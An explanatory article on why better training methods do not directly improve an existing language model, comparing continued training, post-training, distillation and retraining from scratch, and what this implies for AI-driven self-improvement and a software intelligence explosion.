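# Applying algorithmic advances to an existing AI model versus retraining a successor

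## Why a better training method does not at once improve the model that found it

A large language model, the kind of AI model behind ChatGPT and its rivals, is a neural network that uses a long chain of arithmetic to predict what comes next in a text. Its predictions depend on a very large set of numbers called weights. Developers start with random weights, run a training procedure that repeatedly adjusts them until the predictions are good, and then put the finished network to use.

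Researchers keep finding better training procedures, now with help from AI systems. But a better procedure does not by itself improve an existing network, because the old procedure produced that network's weights. To benefit, the developer has to train the existing network further, rebuild it, use it to teach another network, or train a new one from random weights. These options differ considerably in cost and in how much of the improvement they deliver. The choice also affects how quickly AI systems could improve AI.

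### How developers make a model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, divides model development into stages. Two of them, pretraining and post-training, set the model's weights. In pretraining, developers train the network to predict text from an enormous and varied collection. This takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but has not yet learned to behave as an assistant. Post-training adapts the base model for use. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on smaller, chosen datasets, and reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Developers then add software around the model, such as search, memory and other tools, which does not change the weights.

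Developers measure training text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They measure computation in FLOP, each a single arithmetic operation. A model's training compute is the total FLOP used to train it.

In a typical training step, the network predicts the next token at many places in a batch of text. The training program measures the errors and calculates, for each weight, whether a small increase or decrease would have reduced them. A rule called the optimizer then uses these measurements to determine how far to move each weight, and how much to rely on the last few batches as well as the current one. The process repeats with the next batch. When the run ends, the weights are saved as a file of numbers. Running the model on new text uses those numbers but not the optimizer.

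Because methods improve, a FLOP of training buys more today than it did some years ago. Researchers put runs from different years on one scale with a measure called effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

Efficiency is 1 at some reference date, so a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP with methods twice as efficient counts as 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

### An optimizer that halves the compute

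Suppose a company spent 10²⁶ FLOP over 100 days pretraining its current model. While working as a research assistant, the model discovers an optimizer that reaches the same result with half the compute. The discovery does not make the model more capable, because an optimizer changes a model's weights during training and is not used when the model runs. The model still has the weights that the old optimizer produced. Someone could describe the new optimizer in the model's prompt, and the model could then explain it, but its weights would stay the same.

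The company's gain lies in its next run, and it can take the gain in several forms:

- It can run the same chips for the same 100 days and get a model with twice the effective compute, which should be more capable.
- It can train an equally good model on half the chips and save the money.
- It can keep all the chips and have the equally good model after 50 days.

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) interpret OpenAI's step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-3.5 Turbo as mostly a gain in efficiency, and the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 as a gain in capability. They add that developers generally care more about capability. Using a better training method to shorten the training run depends on spreading the work over enough chips at once. In *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, the research group Forethought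 (2025) assumes that developers can do this, and warns that retraining would slow progress much more if they cannot. Even if they can, a company that uses a doubling in training efficiency to finish sooner cannot use the same doubling to make the model more capable.

A halving is realistic over a span of months. Eth and Davidson cite an estimate by the research organisation Epoch that the training efficiency of language models doubled about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. The imagined optimizer would deliver about eight months of ordinary progress in one afternoon.

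The evidence for a single optimizer is more mixed. The long-standing default, AdamW, sets the size of each weight's step separately. A newer rule, Muon, treats the weights of a layer as one matrix and reshapes the whole update. In the experiments in *Muon: Training and Trade-offs with Latent Attention and MoE* (2025), Muon reached any given level of error with 48–52% of the FLOP that AdamW needed, which is very close to the imagined case. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) describes Muon as starting to replace AdamW, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-4.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the models whose developers adopted it for pretraining.

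Other measurements show much smaller savings. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) reports a saving of 10–15% of the training tokens. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Ma (2025) compared ten optimizers after carefully tuning each, and found that the advantage of Muon and its relatives over AdamW shrank as models grew, from 1.4 times at 0.1 billion weights to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. In the study that found the halving, by contrast, the gain rose slightly with model size.

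Some of the variation in estimates comes from whether people measure data or time. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) ran paired tests in which Muon won every main comparison at equal data. But AdamW did better on the language models when compared by training time, because the standard implementation of Muon spent more than half of that time on the optimizer's own arithmetic. Developers could therefore choose differently depending on whether they are short of text or time. Muon probably improves training efficiency by somewhere between a tenth and a doubling, and the halving is best taken as a round number for a large advance.

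The obvious response to the discovery is to keep training the existing model with the new optimizer. Suppose a day of training adds one unit of progress with the old optimizer and two with the new one, and the existing model has reached 100 units. After ten more days with the new optimizer it would reach 120, while a model trained from scratch with the new optimizer would need 60 days to get that far. If progress added up this way, the existing model would keep its head start of 100 units, and there would be no reason to start again.

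The accounting is incomplete, because developers do start again. It assumes that a day of further training does as much for a network already trained for 100 days under a different method as for a new one. It also assumes that the advance can be applied to the old network, which is usually true of an optimizer but may not be true of a new internal structure. Much of the choice between old weights and new ones depends on how badly these two assumptions fail.

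Unlike a better training method, a faster chip helps the existing model at once. If the company moves the same weights onto chips that run them twice as fast, the model can answer in half the time, or twice as many copies can run side by side. The answers are no better, but the model can do twice as much research in a day. Some software advances also help the existing model immediately. Forethought counts among them better prompting, better use of tools, and quantization, which stores the weights with fewer digits so that the model needs fewer computing resources to run.

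### Two readings of "self-improvement"

Writers on AI have long used "self-improvement" and neighbouring phrases for two processes that differ on exactly this point.

The statistician I. J. Good (1966) described the older idea, a line of successors, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", and Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. On this wording, the designer and the machine it designs are separate, and someone or something still has to build the second machine from the first one's design.

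The other idea is a single system that rewrites itself. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, called such a system a seed AI: "an AI designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement." He pictured a program made of many interacting parts. At first the AI would tune small parts for which its programmers had supplied clear measures of success. Much later it would invent new algorithms and fit them into itself. LessWrong's *Seed AI*, an entry on a discussion site where Yudkowsky's ideas are common currency, puts it more bluntly, as an AI that recursively rewrites its own source code without human intervention. In a program of that kind a better routine takes effect the next time the program calls it, and hardly any time passes between finding an improvement and having it. (Yudkowsky did not expect a quick start. In the early stages,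 he thought, human programmers would do nearly all of the improving.)

Today's language models have source code, but most of their ability is in their weights, which a programmer, human or AI, could not read and revise like code. Better code for running a model can make it faster or cheaper, but better training code does not change the existing weights. To change broadly what the model can do, developers mostly have to train it.

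Yudkowsky called a process weakly self-improving when a constant intelligence works on a growing stock of knowledge. His example was human culture, which accumulated discoveries while the human brain stayed much the same. In a strongly self-improving process, the gains raise the intelligence that does the improving. By that test, a language model whose weights stay fixed between training runs is like the human brain in his example. It can add to the stock of training methods every day without becoming more intelligent, apart from what better prompts and tools can add. The process becomes strongly self-improving only when those methods produce new or updated weights.

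Later wording has blurred the distinction between upgrading a system and building a new one. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) restates Good's thesis in terms of a machine intelligence that could build "a smarter version of itself", which could mean either.

The difference determines how long each round of improvement takes. A seed AI can install an improvement once it finds one, but with successor models, someone has to pay for a training run and wait for it to finish before the improved model can look for the next improvement. In March 2025, Forethought estimated that such a run takes about three months. Research can continue during the run, but only with the old model. Eth and Davidson consider training time one of two main obstacles to a software intelligence explosion, their term for accelerating progress from AI systems improving AI software on fixed hardware.

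In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky uses the first nuclear reactor to illustrate how much a delay of this kind can slow growth. In the reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, so the reaction grew. About 0.6% of the neutrons were released late, by the breakdown of short-lived fission products. Without them, each neutron would have led to only 0.9946 new ones, too few to keep the reaction going, so growth had to wait for the late neutrons. The reaction doubled every two minutes. It would have doubled every tenth of a second if the neutrons released immediately had been enough to reach 1.0006 on their own.

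Yudkowsky offers the reactor as a simple starting case and does not claim that it is analogous to AI. The example still helps distinguish two easily confused quantities, how much each round returns and how long it lasts. Retraining mostly affects how long a round lasts. If developers can apply part of an advance to existing weights, the round gets shorter.

### Routes from a discovery to a working model

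Developers have five broad ways to turn an advance into a better model, and they often combine them.

- Use without new pretraining. The developer keeps the base model and improves the prompts, the tools, the way the model runs, or the post-training. Companies already keep deployed models current in this manner, through repeated fine-tuning and access to outside databases, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes.
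- Continued training. The developer takes the existing weights as the starting point for another large round of training, with new data, a new optimizer or both.
- Conversion or growth. The developer changes the structure of the network, by replacing a component or making the whole thing larger, carries over as many of the old weights as possible, and trains the result further.
- Distillation. The developer trains another model, the student, to imitate the outputs of the existing one, the teacher. The student can have a quite different structure, since it learns from what the teacher produces and has no need of the teacher's weights.
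- Training from scratch. The developer goes back to random weights. Such a run can take up any advance in method, including those that no old network could absorb, and the developer pays for all of the pretraining again.

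## Which advances an existing model can use without new pretraining

Whether an existing model can use an advance, and how much further training that takes, depends mostly on where the advance acts.

| Where the advance acts | Can a deployed model take it up? | Compute cost relative to pretraining | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving code and numerical precision | Yes, with the same weights or a compressed copy | Close to none | Once engineers have tested the new code |
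| Prompts, tools and agent software | Yes, though some tools need a little fine-tuning | Often none, but sometimes far more computation per answer | At once, or after a short fine-tuning run |
| Post-training | Yes, as a new version built on the same base model | Typically under 1% for the methods of 2023; probably under 20% for early reasoning models | After a run much smaller than pretraining |
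| Pretraining data | Partly, through continued training | Grows with the amount of new text | After a large further run |
| Optimizer | Only while the developer trains the model further | The cost of that further training | After a large further run |
| Architecture (the network's internal structure) | Not directly; the developer has to convert the network or start a new one | From a fraction of pretraining to all of it | After conversion and further training, or after a new run |
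| Scale | Not directly; the developer has to enlarge the network or train a larger one | Often more than the original run | After the larger run |

The purpose of an advance does not always show which row it belongs in. Multi-query attention, for example, makes models cheaper to run. Attention is the operation by which a language model relates each token to the ones before it, and multi-query attention reduces the large amount of memory this takes with long texts. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, credits it with no saving in training compute, so its benefit comes when the model is run. But it belongs under architecture, because a developer cannot simply switch it on in an existing model whose weights were trained for the older form of attention.

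YaRN, a method for handling longer texts, is much less expensive than the change of architecture it resembles. It stretches attention layers trained on short texts into a good starting point for long ones. Byrnes (2026) notes in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that the developer then needs much less further training.

### Improvements to serving

Better serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users, helps in the same way as a faster chip, though quantization, which stores the model's weights in fewer bits, can slightly reduce quality. The gains can be large when the first version of the code was crude. Byrnes points out that they are limited because a chip cannot be busy more than 100% of the time and a stored weight cannot take up less than one bit.

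In one reported case, a model helped to improve its own serving. OpenAI's release announcement *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) explains that the company's servers used to split the requests on each chip into a fixed number of chunks, to spread the work over the chip's cores. No fixed number suits every mixture of long and short requests. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, analysed weeks of user traffic and wrote new rules for dividing the work, which increased the speed of token generation by more than 20%. OpenAI credits GPT-5.5 with helping to find and implement improvements in the serving software. The speed figure is OpenAI's own, and the announcement does not separate the model's contribution from the engineers'.

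GPT-5.5 itself ran faster as a result, whereas an improvement to training benefits a later model. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy reported that he had let an AI agent tune the training of nanochat, a small open language model, for about two days. The agent found around 20 changes that lowered nanochat's error on text held back from training. The changes also worked on a network twice as deep. Together they cut training time from 2.02 hours to 1.80 for a nanochat that matches GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. Only nanochats trained afterwards benefit, but the wait hardly matters when training takes about two hours.

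### Prompts, tools and fine-tuning

Advances of this kind are hard to compare, because one may raise a mathematics score by ten points and another may help a model look up facts. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted such improvements into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. They considered a model trained with compute C and measured its score with the enhancement. They then estimated C′, the training compute that a model of the same family would have needed to reach that score without the enhancement:

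compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

A gain of 5 means the enhancement improved the score as much as using five times the training compute would have, and a gain of 1 means no improvement.

Davidson and colleagues give the example of Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates. Davidson and colleagues estimated that GPT-3 had used 20 times as much training compute, so on those tests the fine-tuning helped as much as increasing Toolformer's training compute more than 20 times. The equivalent increase was more than 7 times on another set of questions. On translation it was about 1, meaning almost no improvement, even though one of the tools was a translator. The fine-tuning took about 0.1% of the compute used for pretraining.

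The survey covered fourteen examples in detail. Most had gains above 5 on at least one benchmark, and several had gains above 20. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% as much compute as pretraining, and sometimes less than 0.01%, though fine-tuning on a carefully cleaned set of scientific texts used about 10%.

Asking a model to reason step by step required no training and gave gains above 9 on several benchmarks, but used up to ten times the computation per answer. Another method had the model write 100 solutions and a second, fine-tuned model choose the best. This gave a gain above 26 on a mathematics benchmark but used 200 times the computation per answer. A company with millions of users might reasonably prefer a more expensive training run to using that much computation on every answer.

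The numbers are rough because Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and calculated the gains from other researchers' published results, often as lower bounds. The unit also gives odd results when more pretraining is a poor way to get the same improvement. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, had a gain above 3,900 on instruction following and no gain on many other language tasks. The first figure is probably high more because extra pretraining does little to teach a model to follow instructions than because InstructGPT was very capable. The unit has no meaningful value for agents that do something a bare language model cannot do at all, such as running a chemistry experiment.

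A developer also cannot get these gains again from a model that already has them. Tool use and step-by-step reasoning were add-ons in 2023, but developers have since trained their models to do both. Even in 2023, Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains from step-by-step reasoning when they repeated the calculation with newer models and other datasets.

Later work has not produced a much firmer measure. *Forecasting future gains due to post training enhancements*, a follow-up, concluded that the data were insufficient to project the gains forward, and called for experiments on how well different enhancements combine. Multiplying separate gains can overstate their combined effect. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) combined several improvements to network design and training and measured a 7.9-fold total gain, although the product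 of the individual gains was 21.7. Those improvements acted during pretraining, but the gains from prompts, tools and fine-tuning could easily overlap in the same way.

The most informative later estimate concerns reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* fitted a curve relating training compute to benchmark scores for OpenAI's GPT models, then used it to estimate how much compute would be needed to match o1, the first reasoning model. On PhD-level science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times its training compute. Across several benchmarks and two companies' models, the estimated multiple ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10. The reasoning models had probably used less than 20% more training compute than their non-reasoning counterparts.

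Users can switch off extended thinking in Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which let Epoch AI partly separate the effect of the new training from the effect of longer thinking. The two contributed about equally. Extended thinking also made the model write 10 to 20 times as many tokens, so running the model used up part of the compute saved in training. All these figures depend on guesses about which pairs of models share a base. They also leave out tasks on which reasoning helps little. About a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch examined showed essentially no improvement.

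### Reinforcement learning on an unchanged base model

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an unusually clear case of applying an advance without new pretraining. The Chinese company DeepSeek took a finished base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and trained it further by reinforcement learning alone, without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions, to produce DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. In mathematics, a program compared each final answer with the known one; in programming, it ran the code against a set of tests. The program also rewarded the model for keeping its reasoning separate from its answer. The training method then compared each answer's reward, r, with the rewards of the other answers to the same question:

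A = (r − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes similar answers more likely when A is positive and less likely when it is negative. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct and get a reward of 1, while the other 12 get 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. A is then about 1.7 for each correct answer and −0.6 for each wrong one. DeepSeek ran 10,400 steps with 32 questions per step and 16 answers per question, or about 5.3 million answers in total.

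The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for secondary-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. It reached 86.7% when DeepSeek sampled several answers to each question and took the most common one. The architecture and pretraining did not change, but the answers grew much longer during training, to hundreds or thousands of tokens of reasoning, so some of the improvement came from extra computation per question.

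R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. It had been trained only on tasks with checkable answers, and it was weak at writing and open-ended questions. DeepSeek therefore put its finished product, DeepSeek-R1, through several more rounds of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which also built on DeepSeek-V3-Base.

A jump of 62 percentage points suggests that an old base model has a lot of room for improvement, though Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model produce reliably what the base model could already produce occasionally. They gave base models and their reinforcement-trained versions k attempts at each problem, and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was correct. The trained versions solved more problems with one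 attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models caught up and then overtook them on all the mathematics benchmarks. On one of these, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems at 128 attempts than its trained version.

Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in one set of school mathematics questions. The base model had solved 25 of these problems, and for 24 of them at least one of its answers used valid reasoning.

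DeepSeek's formula helps explain why the base model might limit what this training can achieve. If all 16 answers to a question are wrong, they all get the same reward for correctness, so comparing them on correctness gives no basis for favoring any of them. The method can strengthen a correct line of reasoning only after the model has produced one by chance.

One good reply is that usually only a single attempt counts. A correct answer among 128 attempts is useful only if it can be recognised, which a program can do for a competition problem but not for most research questions. A model whose first-attempt accuracy rises from 15.6% to 77.9% is far more useful, even if the base model would have found many of the same solutions given enough attempts.

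The other reply is that the limit may be specific to the training runs that Yue and colleagues examined. Many of these were small by DeepSeek's standards. One coding model had trained for 832 steps on 12,000 problems. A longer run could in principle teach a model to solve harder problems in stages. Once the model is reliable on easy problems, it may begin to solve slightly harder ones by chance, and training can then strengthen those solutions. This is the idea behind a curriculum, which orders problems by difficulty. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) responds directly to Yue and colleagues, and its full title claims capacity "Beyond the Base Model". Yue and colleagues do not rule out such gains. They present their result as a limit of current methods, and suggest more training and tasks in which the model interacts with an environment over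 many turns.

For a developer deciding whether to keep an old base model, the dispute matters less than it may seem, because both sides accept that reinforcement learning can greatly improve the answers users get. They disagree about how much it can achieve before the base model limits it. If Yue and colleagues are even partly right, a better base model is still worth having, and further post-training of the old one should eventually bring smaller gains.

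### Where past progress came from

How much a model loses by keeping its old weights depends on which kinds of advance make up most of the progress. Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for Epoch's estimate that training efficiency doubled every eight months, or by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023.

Researchers removed well-known improvements from small models and measured how much more compute the models then needed. Most of the improvements, including better optimizers, each cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The researchers also compared the Transformer, the 2017 architecture that underlies nearly all of today's language models, with its main predecessor, the LSTM. The Transformer uses attention to relate all the tokens in a text, while the LSTM processes them one at a time. The Transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run, and the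 researchers estimated it at a factor of 352 for a run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for large runs in 2023.

Correcting how developers divided compute between network size and the amount of training text contributed a further factor of 3.7, and everything else contributed a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, all the factors come to about 3,360. The two large ones make up 88% of that total on a logarithmic scale, which gives equal weight to equal multiplications.

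A developer cannot add either item to an old model through prompts or post-training, though if a network is too large for the text it was trained on, the developer can train it on more text. Josephson reaches a similar conclusion from a literature review and tests on a model with 165 million weights. In his tests, three improvements that work at any scale gave a combined gain of 3.5. He estimates the Transformer's gain at 10 to 50 for large runs, and he thinks advances that help only with large amounts of compute may account for about 99% of the historical total.

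Old weights may not become obsolete as quickly as this suggests, because the switch to the Transformer happened only once. A developer with a recent model already has that factor of 352 in the weights, so only progress since the model's own pretraining matters. Gundlach and colleagues use mixture-of-experts models, in which only part of the network processes each token, to show how much measured progress depends on the starting point. As training runs grow, the advantage of these models over LSTMs appears to increase by about 63% a year. Their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at a factor of about two, so there is no yearly progress by that measure.

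The experiments also used small networks, with at most 29 million weights. In an essay on AI software progress, Epoch AI objects that the extrapolation extends about five orders of magnitude beyond the compute tested. Small experiments could miss recent architectural changes that help mainly at large scale, and Josephson believes that DeepSeek-V3 depended on such changes. Its final training run used 2.8 million chip-hours, against 30.8 million on more powerful chips for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. But the two companies also used different training text, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference came from architecture.

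Training text may explain much of the recent progress. Millidge, in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, argues that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for the progress that growth in compute doesn't explain. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this idea by training small models on combinations of public training recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025, then scoring them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data had improved efficiency by a factor of 12.0 and better recipes by a factor of 3.7.

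Patel and Han warn that both figures could change at larger scales. Careful filtering may help small networks more than large ones, because small networks have little capacity to spare for poor text. Many recipe changes were valuable because they kept very large runs from failing, a benefit that does not appear as a saving in a small run. Patel and Han also think pretraining progress matters less than it did, since much of the improvement of the last two years has come from reinforcement learning.

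Byrnes divides progress into five classes: the core learning method, ways of handling longer texts, optimisations for particular hardware, better data, and changes such as reinforcement learning that he does not think can be measured as efficiency gains. He estimates that, apart from the Transformer and the correction to how compute is divided, the core method has improved less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year.

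As a check, he uses nanochat, which costs about $73 to train to the level of GPT-2, compared with the roughly $43,000 OpenAI spent. He suggests that this 600-fold fall could combine factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from the learning method, 2.5 from optimisations and 8 from data. This breakdown is a plausible reconstruction, not a measurement, but its ordering matches Patel and Han's result.

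Others estimate much faster progress. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, has put gains from algorithms and efficiency at about four times a year. Byrnes suspects this counts some hardware gains twice, though he says he has no experience training language models. The guess in Epoch AI's essay is about ten times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, while Patel and Han measured 1.57 for data and recipes together. Much of the gap arises because Epoch's figure includes post-training, while Patel and Han's covers only public pretraining methods at small scale.

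Some of the disagreement is real, however. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a reply to Byrnes, points out that Google DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, matched two open model families from 2023 on a test of common sense while using about a tenth of the compute. The reply finds nothing in the Gopher paper that obviously explains the difference. The oldest model was the most efficient, so the example is poor evidence of rapid progress over time, but it does suggest that developers' unpublished choices can matter as much as the named inventions researchers can test.

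If most recent progress in pretraining has come from data, an existing model can probably benefit from more of that progress than the history of the Transformer suggests, because the developer can train the old network on better text without changing its structure. Patel and Han found that the gains from data depended little on which recipe they used, so even an older design should benefit. But they trained every model from scratch, so their experiment does not show whether better text helps as much when a network has already learned from trillions of tokens of worse text.

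## Continuing to train an existing model with new data or a new optimizer

A developer can continue training an existing network with better text or a better optimizer, starting where the last run stopped. If the network keeps its shape, the developer loads the saved weights, resets the optimizer's running averages, chooses a new schedule for the size of the training steps, and trains on the new text. This is difficult because the first run was set up to end. By then, the steps were tiny and the weights were fitted to text that the developer now wants to add to or replace.

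### Raising the learning rate again

The learning rate is the number that scales every change to the weights. Developers raise it over the first steps of a run, because large steps at the very start can make training erratic, and lower it for the rest. Large steps make quick progress early on. Near the end they would keep overshooting, and smaller ones let the weights settle. Many developers lower the rate along half a cosine wave:

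learning rate = low + ½ × (high − low) × (1 + cos(π × s))

Here s is the fraction of the decline completed, so the rate falls from "high" when s is 0 to "low" when s is 1. In *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024) used a high of 0.0003 and a low of 0.00003, then tested what happens when training resumes.

In one study, researchers trained a network with 405 million weights on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, a public collection of mostly English text. They then continued training on either 300 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a newer collection from similar sources, or 200 billion tokens of German web pages. One run kept the learning rate at the low value where the original training ended, and another returned it to the original peak and held it there. Several others raised the rate to a peak and then lowered it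 again, which is called re-warming and re-decaying. These runs learned the new text best, by a clear margin.

Re-warming also worsens the network's performance on its earlier training data, and a higher peak learning rate worsens it more. Ibrahim and colleagues measured this as a rise in loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct next token. A rise of 0.1 means the model typically assigns the correct token about 10% less probability than before. With the original peak, loss on held-out Pile text rose by as much as 0.35 after the switch to SlimPajama. It rose by up to 0.1 even when the new text was more of the Pile, so the larger steps alone cause part of the harm. The networks did not recover quickly from this harm.

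A developer who plans ahead can avoid re-warming the learning rate. In the schedules that Ibrahim and colleagues propose, the rate rises once, falls to a moderate level and stays there for as long as training continues. To release a model, the developer makes a copy and lowers its rate over a relatively short stretch of training. The original stays at the moderate rate so that it can continue training on new text. On 300 billion tokens of SlimPajama, these schedules reached about the same final loss as a cosine schedule. In another test, the model trained on three successive portions of 100 billion tokens and showed almost no forgetting between them.

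This was a fairly easy test, since all three portions came from the same collection and only the 405-million-parameter network was used. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that holding the learning rate constant for a long time may work less well over many more tokens. But the idea has been useful at a much larger scale. They cite DeepSeek, which took a version of its DeepSeek-V2 model from before the learning rate had fallen and trained it on a further 6 trillion tokens. The model became much better at writing code and kept most of its ability in ordinary language.

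### Mixing old text with the new

A network forgets because each training step adjusts the weights to reduce the error only on the current batch. Training on German text alone will make changes that improve the model's German even if they worsen its English. The usual protection is replay, which mixes some of the old text into every batch. DeepSeek used 30% old text in the run just described.

Ibrahim and colleagues varied the share of old text while holding the total number of tokens fixed, so every replayed token displaced a new one. Before the second round, the small network's loss on the Pile was 2.17. The losses afterwards were as follows, with lower numbers better:

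| Old text in the second round | Pile, after SlimPajama | SlimPajama | Pile, after German | German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.44 | 2.50 | 3.56 | 1.11 |
| 1% | 2.26 | 2.50 | 2.83 | 1.12 |
| 5% | 2.23 | 2.51 | 2.57 | 1.12 |
| 10% | 2.21 | 2.51 | 2.46 | 1.13 |
| 50% | 2.16 | 2.54 | 2.24 | 1.22 |
| New network trained on all the text | 2.17 | 2.53 | 2.26 | 1.25 |

When a model trained on the Pile was trained further on SlimPajama, replaying Pile text as 1% of the tokens prevented about two thirds of the forgetting, without measurably reducing what the model learned from the new data. German text differs more from the Pile and needed more replay. With 25% old text, the model's average loss over English and German equalled that of a model trained from scratch on both.

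The result held for a network of 9.6 billion weights, which Ibrahim and colleagues tested by switching its training data to SlimPajama. With 5% replay, its average loss was 1.89, against 1.87 for a network trained from scratch on all the data, and its average score over a set of standard tests was 47.7, against 48.0. The gap was much larger on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, where the continued network scored 28.8% and the one trained from scratch scored 37.8%. Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that the limited amount of training text caused this gap, and they point to a later model whose MMLU score rose when its developers used the same techniques.

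An update with SlimPajama takes 300 billion tokens, while retraining on both collections takes 600 billion, so updating uses half as much compute. For German, an update takes 200 billion tokens and retraining takes 500 billion, a saving of 60%. Both comparisons exclude the first 300 billion tokens from the update, because a company with a model in use has already trained on them. The saving grows as more collections are added, because retraining has to go through all of them each time.

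In these comparisons, Ibrahim and colleagues aimed only to match a retrained network that used the same design and optimizer as the old one. They showed that old weights can be trained on new text almost as well as fresh ones. A company that started again would also adopt every improvement in method since its last run, and the experiment does not measure how much the company would give up by keeping its old methods.

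It also covers mainly one update, whereas a company that never retrains from scratch would need dozens. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) simulated that situation with 114 monthly collections of web pages, from May 2013 to July 2024. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 110 billion tokens from the first month, then divided the remaining training tokens equally among the other 113 months. For comparison, they trained seven models from scratch, each on all the text available up to a cutoff date, with the cutoffs about two years apart.

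The best continued run drew half of each month's training tokens from earlier months' data and lowered the peak learning rate each month. It used 440 billion tokens in all and matched or beat the series of seven networks trained from scratch on nearly every measure of loss on held-out web text. Those seven networks used 1.16 trillion tokens in total, 2.6 times as many.

Whether that is a saving depends on how many of the updates a developer needs. The last of the seven from-scratch networks used about 220 billion tokens, so a developer who wanted just one good model in July 2024 could have trained it from scratch with half the compute of the continued run. At equal numbers of tokens seen, the from-scratch networks were somewhat better on web text. The last of them also scored slightly higher across 22 standard tests, with 50.6 points against 48.8 to 50.1 for the full-budget continued runs.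 Li, Armandpour and colleagues suggest that the heavy early dose of 2013 text may be one reason.

Their results also qualify two pieces of earlier advice. Ibrahim and colleagues had re-warmed the learning rate to roughly its original peak, but in the monthly runs the best fixed peak was one thirtieth of the first month's, probably because each round was so short. *Predictable Scaling Laws of Optimal Hyperparameters for LLM Continued Pre-training* (2026) likewise reports that a lower rate, such as 0.0001, gave steadier late training than more aggressive schedules. Replaying old text helped with mathematics questions and with the documentation of NumPy, a software library that goes back to the 1990s, but it hurt with questions on Stack Overflow, a programmers' forum, and with the documentation of PyTorch, which appeared only in 2016.

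### Warm starts in image recognition

Earlier results on images are much less encouraging for reuse. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2019) trained an 18-layer image classifier on half of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, until it stopped improving, then continued training it on the whole training set. They trained a second classifier on the whole set starting from random weights.

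Both networks learned to classify the training pictures equally well, but the warm-started network did worse on new pictures. It got 51.7% correct against the other's 56.2% under plain gradient descent, and 74.4% against 78.0% under Adam, AdamW's predecessor. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, the gap under Adam was more than six points. When pictures arrived a thousand at a time and training resumed after each addition, the gap widened over time.

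Ash and Adams tried many combinations of learning rate and batch size to help warm-started networks catch up with networks trained from scratch. Some did catch up, but they took about as long to train as new networks, and their final weights bore little relation to their starting weights. They had caught up by forgetting the first round of training, so the warm start gave no benefit.

A simpler remedy worked better. Before each new round, Ash and Adams shrank every weight towards zero and added a little random noise:

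new starting weight = λ × old weight + noise

The factor λ lies between 0 and 1, and the noise comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and a small standard deviation σ. If λ is 0.4, a weight of 0.5 becomes 0.2 plus the noise. With λ at 1 and no noise, this is an ordinary warm start, and as λ approaches 0 it becomes a fresh start.

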